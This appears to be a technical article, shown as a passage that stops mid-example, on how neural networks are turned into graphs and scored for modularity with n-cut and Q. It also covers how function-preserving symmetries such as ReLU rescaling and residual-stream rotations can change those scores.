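# Modularity Scores for Neural Networks: Dependence on Weight Scaling, Rotation and Choice of Basis

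## How is a neural network turned into a graph and scored for modularity?

A system is modular when it divides into parts whose components interact strongly with each other and only weakly with the other parts, like the organs of a body or the libraries of a software project. It is harder to tell whether artificial neural networks have such parts, because training, not a designer, sets their weights. If a network did consist of modules, interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a network computes its outputs, could study each module separately and then combine what they had learned.

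One way to look for modules in a neural network comes from network science. The method treats neurons as the nodes of a graph and weights as its edges, searches for groups of nodes with strong edges inside and weak edges between, and computes a score for how well the best grouping achieves this. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to image classifiers.

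### Layers, functions and bases

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. In the plainest kind, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, each layer takes a vector x, multiplies it by a matrix W, adds a vector b, and applies a fixed function σ to every entry of the result:

h = σ(Wx + b)

The entries of h are the activations of the layer's neurons. W_ij is the weight of the connection from neuron j in the previous layer to neuron i in this one, and b_i is neuron i's bias, a constant that shifts the point at which the neuron switches on. The function σ is an elementwise nonlinearity, which acts on each neuron's value separately. The most common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without σ, a stack of layers would reduce to a single matrix multiplication.

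A network's function is its map from inputs to outputs, and different weights can implement the same function. A network with a single hidden neuron, no bias, an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 outputs 3·ReLU(2x). Changing the incoming weight to 6 and the outgoing weight to 1 makes the output ReLU(6x). Both networks return 6x for positive x and zero otherwise, so they compute the same function.

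The activations of a layer with D neurons also form a single point in a D-dimensional space. A basis is a set of axes for that space, and the neuron basis has one axis per neuron. Other axes locate the same points equally well. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) sorts the possible changes of axes into three nested families. A permutation only reorders the coordinates. An orthogonal map, or rotation, is a matrix M with MᵀM = I. It keeps all lengths and angles but mixes the coordinates, so a 45-degree turn in two dimensions takes the activation (1, 0) to roughly (0.71, 0.71), spreading one neuron's value over two coordinates. An invertible linear map may also stretch and shear, as long as another matrix can undo it. Saha and colleagues limit how unevenly it may stretch, because a map that almost flattens some direction is technically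 invertible but nearly useless in practice.

### The neuron graph

Filan and colleagues turn an MLP into a graph by making each neuron a node, including the input pixels and output units. They connect neurons in adjacent layers with edges, and each edge's strength is the absolute value of the weight between its two neurons. The graph's adjacency matrix A is symmetric, and A_ij is the strength of the edge between neurons i and j, or zero if there is none.

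A does not include the network's biases. It also ignores the signs of the weights, so a strongly inhibitory connection counts as just as close a link as a strongly excitatory one. The edges are undirected, so the graph does not record the direction of computation. It also leaves out neurons that have lost all their connections, which happens often when the training procedure deletes weights.

Convolutional networks (CNNs) need an extra step. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image and produces a stack of filtered images called channels, so its weights are not stored as one matrix entry per pair of neurons. Filan and colleagues treat each channel as a node. The strength of the edge between an input channel and an output channel is the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of the two-dimensional slice of filter weights connecting them. Using the square root of the sum of squares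 instead gave similar results. They leave out the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end. Where batch normalization, which standardizes each channel's values, sits between two convolutional layers, they include its scaling factors in the weights.

This method assumes that the size of a weight measures how closely two neurons belong together. In *Analysis of weighted networks*, Newman cautions that not every edge weight is suitable for finding communities. He gives the example of air traffic, where many people fly between Los Angeles and Tokyo, but this does not make the cities close or similar.

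### The normalized cut

The score is computed from three quantities defined on the graph. The degree of a neuron is the total strength of its edges, d_i = Σ_j A_ij. The volume of a group X is the sum of its members' degrees, vol(X) = Σ_{i in X} d_i. W(X, Y) is the total strength of the edges between groups X and Y.

The obvious way to divide the graph is to make the total strength of the edges between groups as small as possible. This works badly. As von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, points out, the cheapest cut often just separates one node from all the rest. The normalized cut, or n-cut, corrects for this by dividing what leaves each group by the group's volume:

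n-cut(X_1, …, X_k) = Σ_i W(X_i, everything outside X_i) / vol(X_i)

A lone node sends all of its edge weight outside, so it contributes a full 1 to the sum, and cutting it off is no longer a bargain. A low n-cut means a modular graph. (Von Luxburg's formula carries an extra factor of 1/2 that Filan and colleagues omit, so numbers from different papers may differ by a factor of two.)

For example, suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, arranged in two parallel chains. Weights within a chain have absolute value 4, and weights between the chains have absolute value 1. If each chain is a group, its input and output each have degree 5 and its hidden neuron has degree 10, so its volume is 20. Four edges of strength 1 connect it to the other group, so the n-cut is 4/20 + 4/20 = 0.4. If all eight weights had the same absolute value, the edges between the groups would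 account for half of each group's volume, and the n-cut would be 1.

The n-cut can also be interpreted as a probability, as Filan and colleagues show in an appendix. If you pick one of the k groups at random, then pick one of the edge ends attached to that group with probability proportional to the edge's strength, the probability that the edge leads out of the group is the n-cut divided by k. Von Luxburg presents a related result about random walks, in which a walker moves from node to node along edges chosen with probability proportional to their strength. For two groups, the n-cut equals the probability that a walker in the first steps into the second, plus the probability of the reverse. She states the theorem for graphs that are not bipartite. A layered network's graph is bipartite, since every edge joins an odd-numbered layer to an even-numbered one, but the result still holds because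 the proof uses only a single step from a starting node drawn with probability proportional to its degree. Minimizing the n-cut therefore means looking for regions of the network in which the walker tends to stay.

### Finding the groups

Any partition has an n-cut, but the interesting one is the lowest, and finding it is NP-hard: no known algorithm does so efficiently for every graph. Spectral clustering is the usual way around this. It starts from the graph Laplacian L = D − A, where D is the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal. If one assigns a number f_i to every node, then

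fᵀLf = ½ Σ_ij A_ij (f_i − f_j)²

which is small when strongly linked nodes get similar numbers. In a graph that falls into k entirely separate pieces, exactly k independent assignments bring this expression to zero, and each of them is constant on every piece. When the pieces are only nearly separate, the assignments with the lowest values still come close to marking them out.

Filan and colleagues compute the k lowest such assignments, which are the first k eigenvectors of the normalized matrix D⁻¹L. This gives each neuron k numbers, which are its coordinates in a k-dimensional space. The k-means algorithm then groups the neurons by position into k clusters, each around its own centre. They set k to 12 and report the n-cut of the resulting partition as the n-cut of the network.

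The algorithm lets the f_i take any real value, although the original problem requires group labels, so its answer may be poor. Von Luxburg states that there is no guarantee that it will be good. For one family of ladder-shaped graphs with some rungs missing, a close relative of this algorithm provably cuts the ladder lengthwise through every remaining rung, even though cutting two edges would split it evenly. A network's reported n-cut is therefore an upper bound on the lowest possible n-cut, and a high value could mean either that the network has no good division or that the algorithm missed it.

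### Q, the other common score

Network scientists more often use a score they simply call modularity, or Q, which Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced. Its idea is that few edges between groups prove little by themselves; there must be fewer than chance would produce. Let e_g be the fraction of all edge weight that lies inside group g, and a_g the fraction of all edge ends that attach to it. If edges formed at random while every node kept its degree, a fraction a_g² would fall inside the group. So

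Q = Σ_g (e_g − a_g²)

and high Q means modular. In the two-chain example each group holds 0.4 of the edge weight and half of the edge ends, which gives Q = 2 × (0.4 − 0.25) = 0.3; with equal weights, Q is 0. The n-cut uses the same two ingredients, since each group's term in it equals 1 − e_g/a_g. Unlike the spectral method above, Q does not require the user to fix the number of groups beforehand. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, counts it as an advantage of his own algorithm for maximizing Q that it can decline to divide a network at all.

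Both approaches are still used on neural networks. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) computes Q from the weight matrix of a recurrent network (one whose neurons feed back into each other) and, separately, from the correlations between its neurons' activities. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) combines spectral clustering with a version of Q that accounts for signs.

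### Comparing with shuffled weights

A raw score is hard to interpret. The best partition of a random graph can also have a high Q, because a search over many partitions exploits chance fluctuations. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) therefore treats a maximum Q as meaningful only if it clearly exceeds the maximum expected for a random graph of the same size. The n-cut has a similar weakness, because a clustering algorithm can exploit any unevenness in the weights, and a network with many zero weights is easy to cut regardless of what it computes.

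Filan and colleagues compare each trained MLP with 50 shuffled copies, made by randomly rearranging the entries within each weight matrix. Shuffling preserves the set of weight values in every layer but destroys their arrangement. They cluster the copies in the same way and compare the trained network's n-cut with theirs. They call a network more clusterable in absolute terms when its n-cut is lower, and more clusterable in relative terms when its n-cut is lower compared with those of its shuffled copies. A network with a lower n-cut than all 50 copies has a p-value just under 0.02.

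Their main MLPs had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each and learned to classify small images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The networks trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data), then for 20 more with pruning, which removed weights until 90% of them were zero. Some networks also trained with dropout, which sets activations to zero at random during training, or with an L1 or L2 penalty on the absolute or squared size of the weights. Before training, the n-cuts lay between 10.2 and 10.4. Twelve groups of equal volume, chosen without regard to the edges, would score about 11, so an untrained network has almost no structure. On MNIST, the averages over five training runs were as follows.

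| Training | Pruned? | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Runs below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | no | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| No regularization | yes | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | yes | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | yes | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | yes | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |

The dropout result is the clearest positive one. The standard deviation among the shuffles was about 0.04, so the gap of 0.9 is far larger than chance would explain. The effect is still modest. Dividing the scores by 12 gives the average share of a group's edge weight that leaves the group, which is about 70% in the trained networks and 77% in the shuffles. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used four groups and described its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

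In the L1 row, by contrast, the shuffled copies are far easier to cut than the trained networks, probably because a few large weights among many tiny ones leave small clumps of neurons almost detached. Filan and colleagues saw something similar in some L2-trained networks, whose n-cuts fell close to zero when small groups of neurons nearly disconnected from the rest. They retrained those networks until the score was well above zero. Small convolutional networks trained on MNIST also failed the comparison. After pruning without other regularization, they averaged 10.46, against 10.03 for their shuffles. Six large networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection all passed, with p-values of 0.01 or 0.02, though ResNet-50 scored only slightly lower than its shuffles, at 4.125 against 4.185. The result also depends on k, since none of the pruned MLPs beat its shuffles with two groups instead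 of twelve.

Filan and colleagues hypothesized that clusters reflect division of labour, arising when different parts of a network compute different things independently, and they built datasets to test this. In one, each image shows two digits side by side and the network must output the last digit of their sum, so it helps to process the halves separately before combining them. Pruned networks on this task had an average n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffles. When the two halves always showed the same digit and the answer was that digit, the gap was smaller (8.92 against 9.04), which fits the hypothesis. A test with mixtures of two unrelated datasets did not fit it. If each dataset had its own region of the network, the mixture should have produced lower n-cuts than either dataset alone, but its scores fell between theirs.

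Experiments on random images with random labels showed that training alone does not create clusters. Networks that could not learn the labels scored the same as their shuffles after pruning, 9.34 against 9.33. When there were few enough images to memorize, networks trained without dropout averaged 8.75, against 9.15 for their shuffles. The clusters therefore come with learning something, which is a reason to take them seriously but does not show that a cluster is a functional unit. The paper's conclusion goes no further than "giving hope that networks are also in some sense modular".

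The shuffles control for the possibility that the scores reflect only the sizes of the weights in each layer, but not for the effect of rescaling individual neurons. Multiplying all the weights by a single constant leaves the n-cut unchanged, because the constant cancels between numerator and denominator. Using different factors for different neurons can change the n-cut without changing the function the network computes. In the one-neuron network described earlier, the edges of strength 2 and 3 became edges of strength 6 and 1 while the outputs stayed the same for every input. Filan and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried rewarding low n-cuts during training, and fixed the size of each hidden neuron's incoming weights to prevent it. Rotations cause the same problem in architectures that permit them, unless something makes the neuron axes a privileged basis. Two networks that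 behave identically on every input can therefore receive different modularity scores.

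## Which changes to the weights leave the function unchanged?

A reparameterization is a change to a network's weights that leaves its input-output function the same. Many reparameterizations depend only on the architecture, so they work for any weight values. These form the architecture's symmetry group. The weight settings that the group can reach from a given starting point are that point's orbit.

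Most of these symmetries transform the output of one weight matrix and change the next matrix to undo the transformation. Which transformations the next matrix can undo depends on what lies between the two, such as a nonlinearity, an attention score or a normalization step.

### Hidden layers

Two consecutive layers of an MLP compute W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. Suppose one multiplies both W₁ and b₁ by an invertible matrix A. The nonlinearity then receives Az instead of z = W₁x + b₁. If some invertible matrix B satisfies

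σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every vector z,

then the hidden activations change from σ(z) to Bσ(z), and replacing W₂ with W₂B⁻¹ restores the output. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of matrices A that have such a B the intertwiner group of σ, and they derive it for a range of nonlinearities. Each hidden layer of a plain MLP can have its own A. The input and output units have no such freedom, because their order and scale are part of the function.

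If the layer is linear, σ is the identity and every invertible A qualifies, with B = A. A linear layer with 256 units therefore has 256² = 65,536 continuous degrees of freedom. With an elementwise nonlinearity, the group of allowed A is much smaller. Permutations always qualify, because σ applies the same function to every entry, so reordering the entries before or after σ gives the same result.

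Mixing neurons is impossible for any elementwise σ that is neither constant nor linear and is differentiable except at finitely many points. Godfrey and colleagues prove this by differentiating the equation above. Taking the derivative of entry i with respect to z_j gives

a_ij σ′(a_i1 z_1 + a_i2 z_2 + …) = b_ij σ′(z_j).

Suppose row i of A has a second non-zero entry, a_ik. If z_k varies while z_j stays fixed, the right side stays constant but the left side changes, because the slope of σ is not the same everywhere. So each row of A can have only one non-zero entry. An invertible matrix of this kind only reorders and rescales the neurons, so the 45-degree rotation from the previous section is not a reparameterization of a ReLU layer.

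It remains to find the numbers c for which σ(cz) = μσ(z) for all z, with some constant μ.

- For ReLU, max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) whenever c is positive, so μ = c. A negative c fails, since at z = −1 the left side is positive and the right side is zero. This gives the rescaling that the one-neuron network illustrated: multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c > 0 and its outgoing weights by 1/c. Leaky ReLU, which gives negative inputs a small slope instead of zeroing them, allows the same rescalings.
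- For tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, c = −1 works because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Nothing else does. For large z both sides approach constants of size 1 and |μ|, so μ is 1 or −1, and comparing the slopes at zero then gives c = μ. One may flip the sign of all of a neuron's weights, incoming and outgoing, together with its bias.
- GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, is zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The condition becomes cΦ(cz) = μΦ(z). A negative c fails, because Φ(cz) would fall as Φ(z) rises. For positive c, letting z grow gives μ = c, and then Φ(cz) = Φ(z) forces c = 1. Only permutations remain.

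GELU is close to ReLU for inputs far from zero, so rescaling a GELU neuron changes the function only somewhat. Godfrey and colleagues measured the root-mean-square difference between GELU(cX) and c·GELU(X) for a standard normal input X. For large c, the difference grows in proportion to c, with a slope of about 0.127. This makes it roughly a fifth of the typical size of c·GELU(X), which is too large to treat the original and rescaled networks as the same function.

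The equation σ(Az) = Bσ(z) does not capture every symmetry, because it does not account for changes to the next layer's biases. The only symmetries it gives for the logistic sigmoid s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) are permutations. But s(−z) = 1 − s(z), so the function also stays the same if one flips the signs of a sigmoid neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, and adds the old outgoing weights to the next layer's biases.

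Other changes to the weights leave the function unchanged without any compensation in the next layer. Because batch normalization standardizes its inputs, multiplying the weights that feed it by a positive constant has no effect on its output. The softmax function, which turns a classifier's final scores into probabilities, gives the same result when the same number is added to every score. Adding the same vector to the incoming weights of every output unit therefore leaves the function unchanged, provided that the network's output is taken to be the probabilities and not the scores. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists both among the symmetries of common components.

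Godfrey and colleagues tested their derivation on a small CNN classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the weights and biases of one layer by a random matrix, froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. When the matrix combined a random permutation with random positive scales, the later layers recovered most of the lost accuracy. When it was a random rotation, they recovered significantly less, as expected if no change to the next matrix can undo a rotation on all inputs.

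A second experiment tested how much of the difference between separately trained networks comes from these symmetries. It joined the early layers of one trained CNN to the later layers of another, trained from different random weights, and allowed only a permutation and positive scales at the joint. At most layers, accuracy fell by less than about 10%, though an unrestricted linear map did better. Two training runs thus produce networks that are similar up to symmetry, but the neurons of one are not exactly a reordered and rescaled copy of the other's.

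### Gated layers

Llama-style language models replace the plain hidden layer with a SwiGLU block. Each of its hidden channels reads the input x twice, with a gate vector g_j and an ungated vector u_j, and writes its result along a vector d_j:

output = Σ_j SiLU(g_j · x) (u_j · x) d_j, where SiLU(z) = z·s(z) and s is the logistic sigmoid.

The factor u_j · x passes through no nonlinearity of its own, so multiplying u_j by c and dividing d_j by c leaves the output unchanged for every input. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, gives this symmetry for positive c, and the same algebra works for negative c. The gate vector g_j cannot be rescaled this way, because SiLU fails the test for the same reason as GELU. Large z would force μ = c, and then s(cz) = s(z) would force c = 1. The length of u_j is therefore arbitrary, while the length of g_j affects the function, which matters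 for any graph that takes edge strengths from both. Permuting whole channels, with g_j, u_j and d_j moved together, also leaves the function unchanged.

### Attention heads

An attention head moves information between the tokens, or pieces of text, that a transformer processes. Each token i has a vector x_i. The head computes a query W_Q x_i and a key W_K x_j, each with d_h entries, and scores how much token i should draw on token j by their dot product:

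score_ij = (W_Q x_i)ᵀ(W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_QᵀW_K x_j.

The head divides the scores by a constant and applies a softmax to get weights a_ij. It then computes a value W_V x_j for each token and outputs W_O Σ_j a_ij W_V x_j.

The query and key matrices affect the attention scores only through the product W_QᵀW_K. For any invertible d_h × d_h matrix M, replacing W_K with MW_K and W_Q with (M⁻¹)ᵀW_Q leaves this product unchanged, because M⁻¹ and M cancel. The value and output matrices likewise appear only as W_O W_V, so for any invertible N, replacing W_V with NW_V and W_O with W_O N⁻¹ also leaves the function unchanged. Each head has its own M and N, and the heads of a layer can also be reordered. With d_h = 64, M and N have 4,096 free entries each. If we regard the query and key spaces as layers of neurons, they behave like linear layers, and the head's function does not depend on the choice of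 axes in them.

This applies to heads without position encoding inside the scores. Many current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which divides the d_h coordinates into d_h/2 planes. In plane k, it rotates each query and key by ω_k times the token's position, with a different ω_k for each plane. For two tokens Δ positions apart, the score becomes x_iᵀW_QᵀR(Δ)W_K x_j, where R(Δ) is a block-diagonal matrix of 2 × 2 rotations.

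The maps M⁻¹ and M now have R(Δ) between them, so they cancel only if M⁻¹R(Δ)M = R(Δ) for every distance Δ, meaning that M commutes with all these rotations. Since each plane turns at its own speed, a commuting M cannot mix planes. Within a plane, the only invertible matrices that commute with the rotations are a rotation times a positive scale. M therefore has one free angle and one free scale per plane, or d_h free numbers instead of d_h², as Bento (2026) states in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*. For d_h = 64, that is 64 instead of 4,096. RoPE does not rotate the values, so the map N is as free as before. In grouped-query attention, where several query matrices share one key and one value matrix, the heads in a group must also share M and N.

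Some compression tools already change a model's weights in ways that leave its function unchanged. Kim points out that some methods equalize the ranges of adjacent layers before storing the weights at lower precision, and that others rotate the internal representation before deleting parts of it. Training alone does not settle the scales either. In the eight public models that Kim checked, making the two matrices in each pair equal in size required scales between 0.837 and 1.077.

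Although those numbers are modest, scales can affect the conclusions drawn from the weights. Kim rescaled the query and key matrices of ELECTRA, a language model trained to classify the sentiment of sentences, without changing its predictions. He then removed 22 attention heads according to the size of their gradients, once before the rescaling and once after, and four of the heads differed. One of the resulting models was 94.84% accurate and the other 50.92%, although both had started from the same function. The experiment used gradients rather than a modularity score, but both depend on the individual matrices, which the function does not determine.

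### The residual stream

The components of a transformer pass information to each other through the residual stream, a vector of d numbers for each token. An embedding matrix E sets its initial value. Attention heads and MLPs read the vector through matrices such as W_Q or an MLP's incoming weights, and add to it through matrices such as W_O or an MLP's outgoing weights. An output head U reads the final vector to produce a score for each possible next token.

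Let R be an orthogonal d × d matrix, so that RᵀR = I. Suppose we multiply every writing matrix, including the embeddings, by R on the left, and every reading matrix, including the output head, by Rᵀ on the right. The stream then holds Rx instead of x. A component that applied W to the stream now computes WRᵀRx = Wx, so it writes Ry instead of y. Since Rx + Ry = R(x + y), the stream after the addition is still R times its old value. By induction over the layers, the network's output is unchanged.

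The additions also require all layers to use the same R. If the stream held Rx and a layer added R′y, no single reading matrix could undo both. Godfrey and colleagues found the corresponding restriction in networks with skip connections, where connected layers must share their A. When a ReLU acts on the stream itself, as in standard residual CNNs, the shared matrix must also be a permutation with positive scales. Transformers apply no elementwise nonlinearity directly to the stream, so the stream allows rotations.

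Nothing so far required R to be orthogonal, since any invertible matrix and its inverse would cancel as well. The restriction comes from normalization. Before a component reads the stream, many current models apply RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size:

RMSNorm(x) = √d · x / ‖x‖.

A matrix A can pass through RMSNorm only if RMSNorm(Ax) = B·RMSNorm(x) for some matrix B and every x. Then Ax and Bx always point the same way, so A must be a positive multiple of B. The equation therefore requires ‖Ax‖ to be a constant multiple of ‖x‖, which makes A a rotation times a positive number. The positive number means that one can also multiply the embeddings and all writing matrices by the same positive constant, which RMSNorm removes. This scaling leaves the function exactly unchanged only if the implementation adds no small constant to RMSNorm's denominator, and it is unavailable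 in models that use one matrix as both embedding and output head.

RMSNorm layers also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, and gains that differ between coordinates do not generally commute with a rotation. But the gains form a diagonal matrix G applied directly before the reading matrices, so one can replace each reading matrix W with WG and set the gains to 1. This leaves the function unchanged, and afterward so does any rotation R.

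LayerNorm, an older alternative, first subtracts the average of the vector's d entries, which removes its component along the all-ones vector 1 = (1, …, 1). After a rotation R, LayerNorm removes the component of Rx along 1, which is the component of x along Rᵀ1. This matches the component removed before the rotation only if Rᵀ1 points along 1, so R must preserve the all-ones direction, up to sign. For a stream with d = 768, this requirement reduces the family of allowed rotations only slightly, from 294,528 dimensions under RMSNorm to 293,761 under LayerNorm.

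*ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026), a study of training algorithms that exploit these rotations, counts LayerNorm with its gains folded as compatible with any R. The derivation above shows that this holds only after changing the writing matrices to subtract the average from every vector written to the stream, and then replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm. The two norms are identical on vectors whose average is zero, and any R is then allowed. If LayerNorm stays in place, a general rotation changes the function slightly.

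Gong and colleagues report measurements that agree with this. They randomly initialized a transformer with about a million parameters, transformed its weights, and recorded the largest change in the predicted next-token distribution. Applying one shared rotation caused essentially no change with RMSNorm and a very small change with LayerNorm. Giving every matrix its own random rotation caused a much larger change.

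LayerNorm allows two more changes that leave the output the same. It subtracts the mean from its input, so one can add the same number to all d entries of any vector that a component writes. With unit gains, the entries of the normalized vector sum to zero, so one can also add the same number to all d entries of any vector that a component reads with.

### The symmetries by component

| Component | Changes that keep the function | Continuous degrees of freedom |
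|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer, n neurons, any elementwise nonlinearity | Reorder the neurons | 0 |
| ReLU or leaky ReLU | Also rescale each neuron by c > 0 | n |
| tanh | Also flip the sign of each neuron's weights | 0 |
| GELU | Reordering only | 0 |
| Linear layer, n units | Any invertible matrix | n² |
| Weights feeding batch normalization, n channels | Multiply each channel's incoming weights by c > 0 | n |
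| SwiGLU block, n channels | Reorder channels; scale the ungated vector by c and the writing vector by 1/c | n |
| Query and key of one head | Any invertible matrix | d_h² |
| Query and key of one head, with RoPE | One rotation and one positive scale per plane | d_h |
| Value and output of one head | Any invertible matrix | d_h² |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm, gains folded | One rotation shared by all reading and writing matrices | d(d − 1)/2 |
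| Residual stream, LayerNorm, gains folded | One shared rotation that preserves the all-ones direction | (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 |

(The residual-stream rows count rotations only, and leave out the overall scale and the all-ones shifts.)

The symmetries of different components combine, so a transformer with GELU neurons has one shared rotation for its residual stream, a free choice of M and N for every head, and a free ordering of the neurons in every MLP. How the change in each row of the table affects clusters depends on the graph built from the weights. For example, sign flips don't change a graph built from the weights' absolute values.

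### Is the list complete?

A list of symmetries is complete for an architecture if, whenever two weight settings compute the same function, symmetries on the list can turn one into the other. Zhao and colleagues survey the known results. Sussmann in 1992 and Fefferman and Markel in 1993 showed that, under certain conditions, two tanh networks compute the same function only if they differ by permutations and sign flips. Some conditions are unavoidable because certain networks have additional symmetries. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the function. If two neurons have identical incoming weights and biases, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters.

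ReLU networks are harder because they can have hidden symmetries, which permutation and rescaling don't account for. The survey takes its simplest example from Grigsby and colleagues. A single neuron that computes ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero for every x when (a, b) is (0, 0) or (0, −1), but no positive scale turns one pair into the other.

Depth makes such cases more common. A neuron in the second hidden layer with only negative incoming weights and a negative bias never switches on, because the first layer's activations are never negative. Its incoming weights can take any other negative values, and its outgoing weights any values, without changing the output. Such weight settings fill a region of positive volume, so random initialization can produce them.

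Still, some ReLU networks have only the ordinary symmetries. According to Zhao and colleagues, Petzka and colleagues proved this for networks with one hidden layer in which no two neurons switch on and off along the same boundary. Grigsby and colleagues proved that when every layer is wider than the input, a set of weight settings with positive volume has no hidden symmetries. Their experiments suggest that hidden symmetries become rarer as the input and the layers widen, and more common as depth increases.

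Kim shows that if both factors of a matrix product inside attention have full rank, two pairs of factors have the same product only if exactly one invertible map takes one pair to the other. However, different products may still produce the same attention. Bento notes that adding the same number to all the scores of one query leaves its attention weights unchanged, because the softmax cancels it.

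### Freedoms that depend on the weights or the data

Hidden symmetries exist only at particular weight settings, so they do not belong to the architecture's symmetry group. Even more weight changes are allowed if the outputs must stay the same only on a dataset instead of on every possible input. With a single input x, one can change W₁ almost arbitrarily and then choose a new W₂ that reproduces the old output, since W₂ has to satisfy only one equation per output unit. Zhao and colleagues call such changes data-dependent symmetries.

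Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, identify three structures in trained networks that give the weights freedom to change without changing the function. They call this freedom degeneracy.

**Dependent activations.** If two neurons in a layer have equal activations on every training input, one can add t to the weight from one of them to a neuron in the next layer and subtract t from the weight from the other without changing the network's outputs on those inputs. More generally, if a fixed linear combination Σ_j c_j f_j(x) of a layer's activations is zero for all training inputs, one can add any multiple of the vector c to the incoming weights of any neuron in the next layer. Each such dependence gives one free direction in weight space per neuron in the next layer.

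**Dependent gradients.** If the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to the values entering a layer's nonlinearity have no component along a direction v for any training input, then changing those values along v does not affect the outputs to first order. One can therefore add to the layer's weight matrix any matrix whose columns are multiples of v, which gives one direction in weight space per neuron in the preceding layer. Larger changes along some of these directions may still alter the outputs through second-order and higher effects.

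**Synchronized ReLUs.** Two ReLU neurons are synchronized if they are active on exactly the same training inputs. Both pass their values on unchanged for those inputs and output zero for all others, so together they act as a small linear layer that is either on or off. Multiplying their incoming weights by an invertible matrix C with no negative entries, and their outgoing weights by C⁻¹, leaves the network's outputs on the training inputs unchanged. Because C has no negative entries, the mixed values have the same signs as before, so the neurons stay active on the same inputs.

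A block of s synchronized neurons has s² free directions, whereas s neurons with different firing patterns have s. Ordinary rescaling is the case s = 1, since every neuron is synchronized with itself. In a linear layer, neurons never switch off, so all of them are synchronized. Where neurons fire together, some of the rotations that the nonlinearity usually rules out therefore leave the function unchanged.

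The same holds for attention heads in one layer whose attention weights agree on all the training data. One can mix their values and undo the mixing in their output matrices. If the value matrices have full rank, a pair of such heads has 2d_h² free directions in addition to the d_h² that each head has from its own N.

Real networks rarely satisfy any of these conditions exactly, so Bushnaq and colleagues treat them as matters of degree. If two neurons differ in firing on only a few inputs, for example, mixing them raises the error only a little. They note that the three kinds can overlap, so adding up their counts may count the same free direction twice. They don't claim that the three kinds account for all the degeneracy in a trained network. They expect trained networks to have a good deal of degeneracy because singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which different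 parameters can give the same function, predicts that training favours solutions with many free directions.

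## Do permutations and rescalings change the clusters?

Permuting neurons does not change the clusters of a neuron graph, but rescaling them can. Both operations can be done in a ReLU layer without changing the network's function, so when the graph is built from raw weights, the same function can have many different modularity scores and sometimes different clusters.

### Permutations only rename the neurons

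Reordering a hidden layer moves each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together, so it only renumbers the nodes of the neuron graph. If P is the permutation matrix, the adjacency matrix A becomes PAPᵀ. Edge weights, degrees and volumes stay the same, so any partition keeps its n-cut after the matching relabelling. The lowest n-cut is therefore invariant (it does not change), and the best partition is equivariant (it changes only by the relabelling). The same holds for Q.

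Spectral clustering inherits both properties, because a permutation only reorders the entries of the eigenvectors and k-means receives the same set of points. The remaining variation comes from k-means, which starts from random centres and can return different clusters when run twice on the same network. Filan and colleagues found the clustering less stable on the large ImageNet models and raised the number of random starts from 10 to 100. The distribution of their shuffled copies doesn't depend on the order of the neurons either, because the entries of each matrix are rearranged at random.

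The exception is any measure that gives neurons a position. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) introduced one in *Seeing is Believing* as part of brain-inspired modular training. They observe that ordinary losses and penalties do not depend on the order of the neurons, whereas in a brain a longer connection uses more energy and space. Their method places each layer's neurons along a horizontal line and adds to the training loss the sum, over all weights, of the weight's absolute value times the distance between the two neurons it connects. Two parallel connections then have a smaller penalty than two crossing ones, although a permutation turns one arrangement into the other. If the horizontal distances are set to zero, the penalty becomes an ordinary L1 penalty and no longer depends on the order of the neurons.

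Liu and colleagues make use of this dependence. Every few hundred training steps, they take the neurons with the largest total absolute weight in each layer and swap each with whichever neuron in the same layer gives the largest reduction in the penalty. A swap changes neither the network's function nor its n-cut, but it affects later training because the new positions alter which weights the penalty pushes hardest toward zero. On a regression task with two independent parts, the trained network separated into two parallel modules that are visible in a drawing of its weights. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) uses the same swaps in networks trained by reinforcement learning.

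### A network whose clusters depend on its scale

A small example is enough to show the effect of rescaling. Take a ReLU network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and two outputs:

y1 = 2·ReLU(2·x1)

y2 = 2·ReLU(2·x2) + (1/c)·ReLU(c·x1)

Hidden neuron h1 carries the signal from x1 to y1, h2 carries the signal from x2 to y2, and h3 carries a weaker signal from x1 to y2. Changing the positive number c rescales h3, as in the previous section. Because ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x) for every positive c, the factors c and 1/c cancel, and the network always computes y1 = 4·ReLU(x1) and y2 = 4·ReLU(x2) + ReLU(x1).

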